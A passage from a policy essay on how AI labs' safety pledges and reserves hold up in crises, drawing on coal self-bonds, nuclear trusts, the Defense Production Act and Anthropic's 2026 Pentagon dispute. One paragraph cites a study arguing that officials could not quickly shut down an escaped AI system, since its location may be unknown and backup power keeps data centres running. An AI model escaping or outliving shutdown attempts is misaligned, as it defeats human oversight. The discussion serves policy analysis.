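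Sureties can fail too. GAO found that Alabama had $760,000 in bonds from a surety that became insolvent, and had collected only $127,000 of that amount by May 2017.

No frontier lab appears to have put money into escrow or a trust for a safety crisis, so these arrangements are still proposals for AI, like Mengesha's forfeitable bonds. A lab could reserve, say, $2 billion to pay for two years of safety staff, outside testing and security for its weights if the lab failed. That would be about 1% of Anthropic's probable cash.

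Agreeing on when to release the money might be harder than finding it. If the lab's managers had to approve each payment, they could refuse in a crisis. If an outside evaluator could release the money alone, the lab might worry about losing it to a false alarm.

### How coal companies guaranteed their own clean-up

Since 1977, federal law has required American coal companies to restore the land they mine. They must also provide a financial guarantee, so that regulators can pay for the work if a company abandons it. But the law lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own legally binding promise to pay.

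Self-bonding began in 1982 because surety companies couldn't supply enough cover for the huge, fast-growing mines of the American West, according to *Reclamation Process Report* (Wendtland and Parfitt, 2019). AI labs now face a similar shortage of insurance, and a lab that insures itself is in much the same position as a self-bonded mine.

Under the federal rules, a company could qualify for self-bonding with a credit rating of A or higher. If its debts were not too high relative to its net worth, it could also qualify with at least $10 million of net worth or $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth. Regulators checked these figures in past accounts, which could overstate what a company was worth when coal prices fell. Cohn (2018), in *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, a report for a network of community groups, notes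 that Peabody Energy cut the value of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion after its bankruptcy.

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, then the three largest American coal companies, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. GAO estimates their self-bonds at about $2 billion and Cohn at $2.3 billion, while Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) gives $3.6 billion, based on securities filings.

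In 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace a $411 million self-bond, but Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. The state then let Alpha keep mining without a valid guarantee, because a working mine was more likely to earn the money for the clean-up. In exchange for holding off enforcement, Wyoming got a $61 million claim that would be paid before other creditors' claims if Alpha was liquidated. In a similar deal, Arch set aside $75 million against more than $450 million of self-bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Coal Mine Companies Should Cover Full Cleanup* (2016).

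A company heading for insolvency should replace its self-bonds, but paying for the replacement uses cash and brings insolvency closer. Cohn calls this the regulator's dilemma. Alpha cited the regulators' demands when it filed for bankruptcy. AIG's collateral calls created the same problem in 2008.

Peabody began applying to renew its self-bonds on 31 March 2016, 13 days before it filed for bankruptcy. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of Coal Self-Bonding in Wyoming* (2018) found no false statements in the application, and Peabody had disclosed a warning in its accounts about whether it could stay in business. It still qualified because the formal guarantor was a subsidiary whose own accounts passed the test. According to Cohn, Peabody had also pledged that subsidiary as collateral for its debts, so the two companies went bankrupt together.

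None of the three companies was liquidated. In their bankruptcy settlements, they all agreed to replace their self-bonds, mostly with surety bonds, and Peabody got cheaper quotes than its managers had expected. Wendtland told Congress in 2021 (*Written Testimony of Kyle J. Wendtland*) that no coal company had ever forfeited a clean-up guarantee in Wyoming under the federal programme. The public therefore did not have to pay for the clean-up, but largely because the companies still had mines worth running. In a liquidation, Wyoming's priority claims would have covered only about 15% of what Alpha and Arch had promised the state.

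### What changed after the coal bankruptcies

The federal government urged states in August 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds, then withdrew the advice in October 2017. GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonds, and still listed that recommendation as open as of February 2026.

Wyoming tightened its own rules in 2019. The subsidiary and its ultimate parent company must now both qualify and have good credit ratings. A company with the strongest ratings can self-bond only 75% of its clean-up costs, and the limit falls to 70% and then 50% for weaker ratings. The state also stopped accepting mining equipment as collateral, as well as letters of credit that the bank had not funded in advance. Wendtland says the companies that qualified under the federal rules before the 2015 bankruptcies would not qualify under Wyoming's new ones.

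Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* reports $3.86 billion in self-bonds nationally, and the total fell to about $1.2 billion in 2017. Sureties took on much of the risk, including the risk of misjudging a company. Cloud Peak Energy voluntarily replaced its self-bonds with surety bonds in 2016, giving its sureties collateral worth 15% of the bonds. The sureties cut the requirement to 5.5% in October 2017 as the coal market improved, and Cloud Peak went bankrupt in 2019. They had reduced their protection shortly before they needed it, but Wyoming could still rely on their other assets.

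Surety bonds work only if the sureties stay solvent. Wendtland warns that one surety may issue many bonds for the same company across several states, and that regulators can't see the agreements between them. A surety that covered every frontier lab would be similarly exposed to a crash in the AI industry.

A bond can also be too small. Between July 2007 and June 2016, American coal operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees. Excluding states' pooled schemes, GAO found that the money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, while regulators did not yet know about the rest. Some shortfalls arose from water pollution that the original estimates had left out, and AI safety costs would be even harder to estimate.

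Regulators also need people to check the guarantees and organise the work. GAO reported in November 2026 that hundreds of idle mine sites had still not been restored and that the federal office in charge had lost 35% of its staff since 2024.

### Trust funds for dismantling nuclear plants

Owners of American nuclear plants must arrange to pay for dismantling their reactors long before they close them, and most of the money goes into trust funds. These funds already exist, unlike the deferred premiums that would pay for a nuclear accident. At the end of 2024 they held about $84 billion for 94 operating reactors, or roughly $900 million each, and the regulator's staff found no shortfalls (Kock 2026, *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*).

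The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* lets a reactor's owner pay the full amount for decommissioning in advance or contribute over time, but the money must go into a separate account that the owner doesn't control. The minimum for a large reactor is $105 million or $135 million in 1986 dollars, depending on its design, and owners adjust it every year for the cost of labour, energy and waste burial. They report on the fund at least every two years, and every year once the reactor is within five years of closing.

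If a reactor owner isn't a regulated utility, its trustee also may not invest the fund in the owner's securities or in those of any other reactor owner. The ban on the owner's securities removes specific wrong-way risk, and the ban on other owners' securities reduces general wrong-way risk, because an accident at one plant could lower the value of every nuclear company.

The same rule would suit an AI lab's reserve. Suppose a lab puts $2 billion of assets into a trust. The invented figures below show what the fund would be worth in a crisis.

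| What the trust holds | Only this lab fails | The whole AI industry crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own shares | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |
| Shares in rival labs | $2bn | $0.4bn |
| Short-term government debt | $2bn | $2bn |

The lab would have to deposit $40 billion of its own shares to guarantee $2 billion, because the shares lose 95% of their value in both cases. Even an ordinary index fund would be risky, because large AI companies now make up much of the stock market.

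Nuclear trusts do own ordinary shares. The investment consultancy Callan (2025) found that the funds covered almost 100% of estimated dismantling costs in 2024, up from 82.5% in 2022, largely because share prices had risen. A crash could reverse that gain. The owner of a working reactor may have decades to make up the shortfall, but a lab might need its reserve in the same week that its shares collapsed.

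The rules also require a fixed-term surety bond to renew automatically unless the surety gives at least 90 days' notice. If the owner doesn't then find an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the surety must pay the full amount into the trust before the bond expires. A similar clause would stop a lab's guarantor from withdrawing just as a crisis approached.

Nuclear regulation lets some owners self-bond, relying on their own guarantee or a parent company's, if they pass a financial test. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* also found that owners' spending from the trust funds needs closer monitoring. Because dismantling a reactor is a foreseeable job whose cost engineers can estimate, the nuclear model fits a lab's predictable duties, such as guarding its weights after it closes, better than it fits compensation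 for a catastrophe.

### Charitable wealth in lab shares

Much larger sums for charity depend on the value of the labs' own shares. The OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake in OpenAI and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It said it would first commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, although later share sales have probably diluted the foundation's stake.

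The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so no one has to keep a promise to donate them, but their value still depends on OpenAI. If an accident cut the company's value by 90%, a $325 billion stake would be worth $32.5 billion, and selling it quickly would push the price down further.

The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had committed to matching their donations. Anthropic once advertised jobs with a three-to-one match on donations of up to half of an employee's equity, and later with a one-to-one match on up to a quarter.

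A pledge is a weaker commitment than a completed gift. American courts will sometimes enforce a promise to donate, for instance when a charity has spent money in reliance on it, but this is difficult if the donor never named a charity. A donor who moves shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account run by a separate organisation, can't take them back. But the donor can still recommend when and on what the fund spends the money, so even an irrevocable gift may not be available for a safety crisis.

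### Whether safety money rises or falls with AI shares

Many donors who fund AI safety work hold shares in AI companies. A short online post, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, argues that this gives the effective altruism (EA) movement, a network of donors and charities, money in the wrong circumstances. Donations are probably needed most if advanced AI goes badly, but AI shares are likely to collapse in that case.

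The opposite view is called mission hedging. A donor who worries about a problem invests in assets that gain value as the problem grows, so that more money is available when the need is greater. On this view, AI shares are a good investment for a safety donor because rapid progress raises both the share price and the need for safety work. If progress stalls, the donor loses money but the work is less urgent.

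| What happens | AI shares | Need for safety money | Effect of holding the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances quickly, with no disaster yet | Rise | Rises | Right-way |
| AI progress stalls | Fall | Falls | Right-way |
| A serious accident drives customers away | Fall | Rises | Wrong-way |
| A recession hits shares while AI keeps advancing | Fall | Stays high | Wrong-way |
| AI proves safe and very profitable | Rise | Falls | Wrong-way, but harmless |

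Mission hedging is therefore more convincing than the objection to it for the years before a crisis, but less convincing for the crisis itself. The post acknowledges that falling AI shares may usually mean disappointing technology, but argues that the technical evidence suggests otherwise.

AI shares may be a weak hedge even before a crisis. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, which uses data up to early 2022, estimates that a simple basket of AI shares would have a correlation of 0.3 at best with AI progress, so progress would account for at most about 9% of the variation in returns. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI test scores, barely higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. The paper also compares putting the next dollar into AI shares with putting it into the best ordinary portfolio, and the ordinary portfolio came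 out ahead in most of the cases tested.

Those numbers are dated, because in 2022 investors mostly had to buy shares in large companies for which AI was a small part of the business. They can now buy shares in Anthropic, which probably follow AI progress more closely, but they are also more exposed to an accident at Anthropic.

Donors could get some of both benefits by selling as prices rise. Suppose a fund's AI shares triple from $10 billion to $30 billion, and it moves $10 billion into government debt. If the shares then fall by 90%, the fund has $12 billion left, compared with $3 billion if it had sold nothing. It would give up some gains if prices kept rising, but in that case it would already have a lot of money.

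### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The online essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that nearly all employees of AI companies, including those who judge whether a model is safe to build or release, receive much of their pay in shares. If stopping a release would lower the share price, these evaluators could lose a lot of money by warning that a model is dangerous. The essay proposes paying them in cash instead.

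An evaluator who earns $400,000 a year and holds $4 million of the company's shares would lose $600,000 if their warning led to a halt that cut the share price by 15%. The more the company's value depends on its next model, the more an honest warning is likely to cost the evaluator. This creates wrong-way risk in the evaluation itself, separate from whether the company can afford to act on the warning.

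Shares can also encourage caution, since they would become worthless if an accident ruined the company. Anthropic's shares rose on news of its November delay, so a halt doesn't always lower the price. But an evaluator may be sure that a warning will delay a release without being sure that it will prevent a disaster.

Cash would remove only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. The evaluator might still own shares from an earlier job at the lab, want a promotion, or fear that a long halt would lead to redundancies. A lab could require evaluators to sell their shares and put a few years' severance pay in escrow. That would be cheap compared with most other reserves discussed here. Anthropic already applies the same principle to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

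### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies make a binding commitment to donate part of any future profits that are large relative to the world's economic output. The companies would sign before they knew whether they would earn that much. Signing could win them goodwill from governments, the public and their own staff, at a low expected cost because such profits are unlikely.

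As an invented example, suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a company promises 20% of any profit above $1.2 trillion, which is 1% of that output.

| Annual profit | Amount due | Profit left after paying |
|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $0 | $1tn |
| $1.3tn | $20bn | $1.28tn |
| $3tn | $360bn | $2.64tn |

The company owes money only when it can easily pay, so its ability to pay carries right-way risk, but its willingness to pay may not. Between the last two rows, profit slightly more than doubles, while the amount the company could keep by breaking its promise rises 18-fold. The company would also have more money for lawyers and lobbying, and could try to move profits to an affiliate outside the agreement. With that much power, it might care much less about the goodwill that made signing attractive.

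On the other hand, the beneficiaries would be suing a company that could pay the $360 billion and still be richer than any other in history, and a sum that large would justify a very expensive lawsuit. A court could make the company pay only if governments remained strong enough to enforce judgments against it.

In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit. In its 2025 reorganisation, it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, some of which went to the non-profit. Those shares are worth a lot now, whereas the caps might never have produced anything. But if OpenAI's profits became enormous, the non-profit could receive far less than under the old terms. OpenAI made the exchange before any payment was due, when investors could already see that the caps might cost them money.

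If a lab gave shares or warrants to an independent trust at the outset, the trust would not depend on the lab's later willingness to donate, though it would still need protection against dilution and against profits being moved elsewhere. The shares or warrants would be of little use in a safety crisis that came before the profits, so a lab that wanted to cover crises both before and after the profits arrived would also need to reserve safe assets.

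## What a government takeover or order does to a lab's promises

A government can pressure a lab to drop a promise about how people will use its model, or order the lab to act differently. Governments are most likely to do this in a war or another emergency, when a limit on military use or surveillance may matter most. An independent trust can keep a lab's money away from its creditors, but it can't protect this kind of promise from a government.

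### From procurement to ownership

| Form of control | What the government does | Use against a frontier lab by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement pressure | Buys only from labs that accept its terms | Anthropic, from January 2026 |
| Blacklisting | Bars agencies and their contractors from using a lab's models | Anthropic, from February 2026 |
| Export controls | Bars foreigners from using a model | Anthropic, June 2026 |
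| Compulsory order | Makes a lab accept a contract or decides who gets its services | Threatened against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Emergency powers | Takes temporary control of equipment or facilities | None known |
| Ownership | Buys or seizes the lab | None |

A lab under procurement pressure or on a blacklist can still keep its promise if it accepts the consequences. A compulsory order can make keeping the promise a crime. If the government owned the lab, it would choose the managers who decide what the lab promises.

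Emergency laws are harder to assess. The Communications Act lets the president take over communications facilities in wartime, but it is unclear whether that would include an AI data centre. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could let the government seize a lab, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners.

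### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to supply the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three powers in the DPA's first title. The government can require a supplier to fill its orders first, which it does routinely. It can make a company accept a contract. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence, though presidents have barely used this power since the 1950s. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

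No court has decided what these powers allow the government to do with a frontier model. The Biden administration used a different part of the act, which covers gathering information, to make developers report on their training and safety tests.

If the government demanded a model without the lab's contractual limits on its use, it could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms. The lab could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell a version without them to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. An order to retrain the model without its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend, because the act doesn't clearly require a company to make something it doesn't already supply. Forced retraining might also violate the lab's freedom of speech, if courts regard training choices as editorial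 decisions.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Those findings would be hard to justify for a model that its owner can copy cheaply and that has several close rivals, but easier to justify for computing power.

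A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would limit these orders to declared emergencies, but the president could still declare the emergency. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, gave the deadline as December 2026 and reported that Trump considered existing law enough to deal with AI threats.

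### Who pays when the lab was following orders

The DPA's liability protection does not lapse, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019), nobody is liable for damages for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

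Suppose the government orders a lab to supply a model without its usual safeguards, and this causes the $500 billion disaster in the earlier example. The lab could have paid $130 billion, but the shield would let it pay nothing. It would also have no financial reason to warn anyone about the danger or to look for a safer way to comply. The lab could still be liable if it was careless in ways the order did not require.

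A lab might escape liability even without a government order. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter with a faulty escape hatch, the Supreme Court created the government-contractor defence. A supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not. A lab might struggle to meet the first condition, because no one specifies a model's behaviour as precisely as the design of a hatch. The duty to warn is useful, but it only requires the lab to warn the government, not the people at risk.

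Victims can sue the US government instead only if it has waived sovereign immunity, and the Federal Tort Claims Act waives it only in part. The Act excludes claims over policy decisions and wartime combat, and it does not allow strict liability or punitive damages, which are Weil's two main proposals for catastrophic AI risk.

In 1947 a cargo of fertiliser, made under a US government programme to help feed occupied countries, exploded in Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court rejected the victims' claims against the government in 1953 because the decisions behind the programme involved official discretion. Congress voted to compensate them two years later.

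The government can also defeat a claim by keeping evidence secret. After a military plane crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the government withhold it on national security grounds without showing it even to the judge. When the report became public decades later, the families argued that it revealed negligence and no military secrets, but a court refused to reopen the case. The government could withhold a lab's safety tests in the same way. It would have a stronger argument if the armed forces depended on the model, since an enemy could learn from the tests how to make it fail.

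Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, shows how several of these protections work together. Chemical companies made it for the government, in some cases under DPA orders. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses couldn't sue the government for injuries arising from military service, so they sued the companies, which settled for $180 million in 1984. The Supreme Court later refused to make the government reimburse the companies, and in 2008 an appeals court used the contractor defence to dismiss further claims against them. The veterans did get help from the government through a 1991 law that made it easier to claim disability benefits.

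### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred its customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

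Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that in January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. It also reports that he met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Officials at the meeting threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the DPA to get the software anyway, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein points out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national defence and the second that it is essential to it.

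Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The designation appeared to rest on section 3252, a procurement law that deals with the risk of an adversary sabotaging military systems. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, found no earlier case of the government using the law against an American company. They thought it covered only products supplied to the Pentagon and so could not support Hegseth's wider ban. That ban was the greatest threat to Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing power, also sell to the military.

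Hegseth made a formal finding on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. Dey and Thomas reported for Reuters that Amodei said the company saw "no choice" but to go to court. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "illegal and baseless" and an unlawful retaliation against the company, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. But she accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it disliked the terms, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*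 (Popular AI, 2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, 2026, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

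On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company never had the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

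### Export controls in June

While those cases were in progress, another department, Commerce, stopped Anthropic from selling its best models. On 2 June Trump had signed an order asking labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The scheme was voluntary and gave officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Ten days later, Commerce used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

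Fortune (2026) reported that the directive applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the government had given no detailed written support for its position. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

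Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The government had kept two frontier models off the market for more than two weeks, which shows that a state can impose a halt quickly. But the directive didn't stop Anthropic from training models, and it left rivals free to sell theirs. Barring foreign staff could also have hindered work on the safeguards if any of the people maintaining them were not American.

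### What Anthropic kept and lost

Anthropic kept both usage limits despite a three-day deadline to drop them, explicit threats and an upcoming stock market flotation. This is better evidence that it will keep its promises than a good record in quiet times, but it dropped its pledge to pause development that same month. Anthropic evidently found it easier to keep a limit on what a customer may do than one on its own development.

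Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over this. The $200 million contract was small, about what the company took in each day in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. The flotation still broke records, even though the prospectus warns, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts whatever the outcome of the case.

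The dispute tested Anthropic's willingness to keep its word, but not what it would do under a compulsory order, because the government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein expected that a lab facing such an order would comply under protest, because refusing carries criminal penalties, and ask a court to block it within days. Whether the lab could keep its promise during those days would depend on the judge.

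The limits also may not have protected many people. Rozenshtein cites reports that other leading labs had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. If the Pentagon used another company's model for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have kept its promise, but the people under surveillance would be no better off.

OpenAI's position is less clear. *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*, an anonymous compilation supporting a legal challenge, states that hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract containing the same two restrictions. If that is right, Anthropic's stand may have helped establish limits elsewhere, but a lot would depend on the wording. A ban that covers only surveillance that is already illegal adds little to "any lawful use", whereas Anthropic wanted its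 limits to apply even where the law allowed the activity.

A written usage limit works only if the customer obeys it, so a lab that wants to be sure the limit holds will build it into the model. But the appeals court majority upheld the designation partly because Anthropic might do that. It also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. If the ruling stands, the safeguards that best enforce a usage limit could also give the Pentagon a reason to blacklist the lab.

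### What a full takeover would change

Nationalisation is one of the political risks Nolan picks out from Anthropic's prospectus. Most accounts of how it might happen are scenarios. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, perhaps through partnerships like those it has with defence companies. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the president uses the DPA to move most of the computing power of trailing American labs to the leader, which gives the leader enough of an advantage to slow down and make its models safer.

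A takeover could achieve what a pause pledge is meant to achieve, because if one owner controlled every American lab, none would need to worry that the others would continue if it paused. But foreign labs would remain, and defence officials might be even less willing than a company to let China get ahead. Under a policy like Anthropic's, which requires no delay in a close race with a careless rival, those officials could continue development without breaking any commitment.

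A takeover would weaken limits on military use and surveillance the most. These limits protect people partly from the government, which would now own the model, decide how to use it and judge whether that use broke the limits. This is specific wrong-way risk. The Constitution and ordinary statutes would still restrain officials, but a voluntary limit that went beyond the law would last only as long as officials wanted it to.

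Outside evaluators might lose access, or keep it only if they published nothing. Government evaluators could do some of the same work and would know more about classified threats, but the public would have to take their conclusions on trust. Secrecy is already growing without a takeover. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models under a framework the administration has not published. It is unclear which models the framework covers and whether labs can still share them with foreign governments, which might want to run their own tests.

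Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights has better prospects. A government can easily afford the storage and would guard the weights closely, so it might look after them better than a bankrupt company would. But if it classified them, outside researchers couldn't study the old models and the people who valued them couldn't use them, which would defeat two of the promise's purposes.

A takeover's effect on claims for damages would depend on how it happened. If the government bought a lab's shares, people with existing claims could still sue the company. If the government ran the models itself, people harmed after that would have to overcome sovereign immunity to sue it, and the lab's insurance might not cover a state's actions. A takeover might also be cheapest just after an accident, when the lab's shares had fallen and its victims most needed money. The owners would have a constitutional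 right to compensation, but people relying on the lab's voluntary promises probably would not.

### Whether the state would keep them better

The best argument for state control is that a government can afford to keep promises that a lab cannot. The United States collects more than $5 trillion a year, roughly 40 times the cash that Mowshowitz counted at Anthropic, and it can borrow more. When the government rescued AIG in 2008, it took a stake of nearly 80%, and AIG's counterparties got their money. A state takeover can therefore make a worthless promise good. But the government chose to pay those counterparties, just as Congress eventually chose to compensate the victims at Texas City, and victims of an AI disaster would be relying on a similar choice.

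Labs cannot keep some promises on their own. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes that the U.S. government take responsibility for the security of frontier labs instead of leaving it to private business decisions. A company would struggle to protect its weights from the best-resourced foreign intelligence services. The government has more relevant experience, and its interest in protecting the weights grows as they become more valuable, which is a right-way effect.

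The state's power to stop a dangerous system is less certain than the June directive might suggest, because Anthropic cooperated. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup generators kept data centres going in two recent grid failures. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous systems, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

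There is also a democratic argument for letting a government override a lab's promise. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders, and a company that sells to the armed forces has no obvious right to decide which lawful operations they may carry out. On this view, the public may be better off if the lab breaks a promise that a legitimate government has overruled, so the performance rate is a poor measure of such promises.

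That argument is much stronger for a law than for a demand from one official. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair, statutory process (EIN Presswire, 2026, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*). The Pentagon's ultimatum did not follow such a process. Congress had not set substantive rules for military AI, so "any lawful use" left most of the choice to the executive. Grabow (2026, *The Defense Production Act*) similarly complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the DPA into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

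Rozenshtein wants Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, to decide how the military may use AI. Congress might set weaker limits than Anthropic's, or suspend its own limits during a war. But statutory limits would apply no matter which lab supplied the model, and a defense secretary could not remove them by giving one company three days to agree.

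## How finance limits wrong-way risk and what carries over to AI labs

A law can bind every lab at once, but legislators still have to find terms that hold up in a crisis. Bank regulators have worked on that problem since 2008. A lab, an insurer or a legislature could borrow their remedies, though all of these remedies work less well for promises about conduct than for promises about money.

### Refusing the promisor's own shares

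When two large financial firms trade derivatives directly with each other, both must post collateral. Under the Basel Committee's *Margin requirements*, neither should accept securities issued by the other firm or a related company, because of wrong-way risk. The BIS's bank capital rules also exclude such collateral.

The 2013 margin standard was a response to the 2008 crisis, but the same fault had appeared at Enron years earlier. Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, held volatile investments and arranged for entities called the Raptors to cover any losses on them. William Powers, who led the board's inquiry, testified to the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 107-773*) that the Raptors' main assets were Enron's own shares. When the investments and the shares fell together, the Raptors couldn't pay. By then Enron had overstated its earnings by more than $1 billion in 15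 months.

Some nuclear trust funds must follow the same rule, and a lab's crisis reserve could too. The reserve should hold only cash and short-term government debt, which would also exclude the shares from major stock indices that the Basel standard lets firms post at 15% below their price.

The rule can't be applied directly to a promise to halt a training run, because it protects money held in an account. The nearest substitute is to give an outsider control of something the lab needs in order to break its promise. For example, an evaluator could hold one of two digital keys required to release a model. This would work better for a pledge about releases than for one about research, because a lab with its own computers could run a copy of the model that doesn't require the keys.

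### Payments that rise with the danger

Margin is collateral that firms adjust as their exposure changes. Variation margin covers what one firm would owe the other today, and firms usually exchange it daily. Initial margin covers how much the debt could grow after a default before the creditor can exit the contract. Under the Basel standard, it should cover 99% of outcomes over ten days, based on data that include a period of financial stress.

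Suppose a claim grows from 100 to 130. The debtor posts another 30 in variation margin. If the debtor then defaults and the claim reaches 140 before the creditor can replace the contract, the initial margin covers the last 10.

Before 2008, AIG and the bond insurers sold protection without posting collateral upfront, and the collateral calls AIG later received hastened its collapse. The Basel Committee therefore discourages "cliff-edge" triggers and wants margin to be high enough in calm periods that it doesn't have to jump in a crisis. The Basel Committee and IOSCO's *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025) found that firms exchange much more margin than in 2012, mostly as cash and government bonds.

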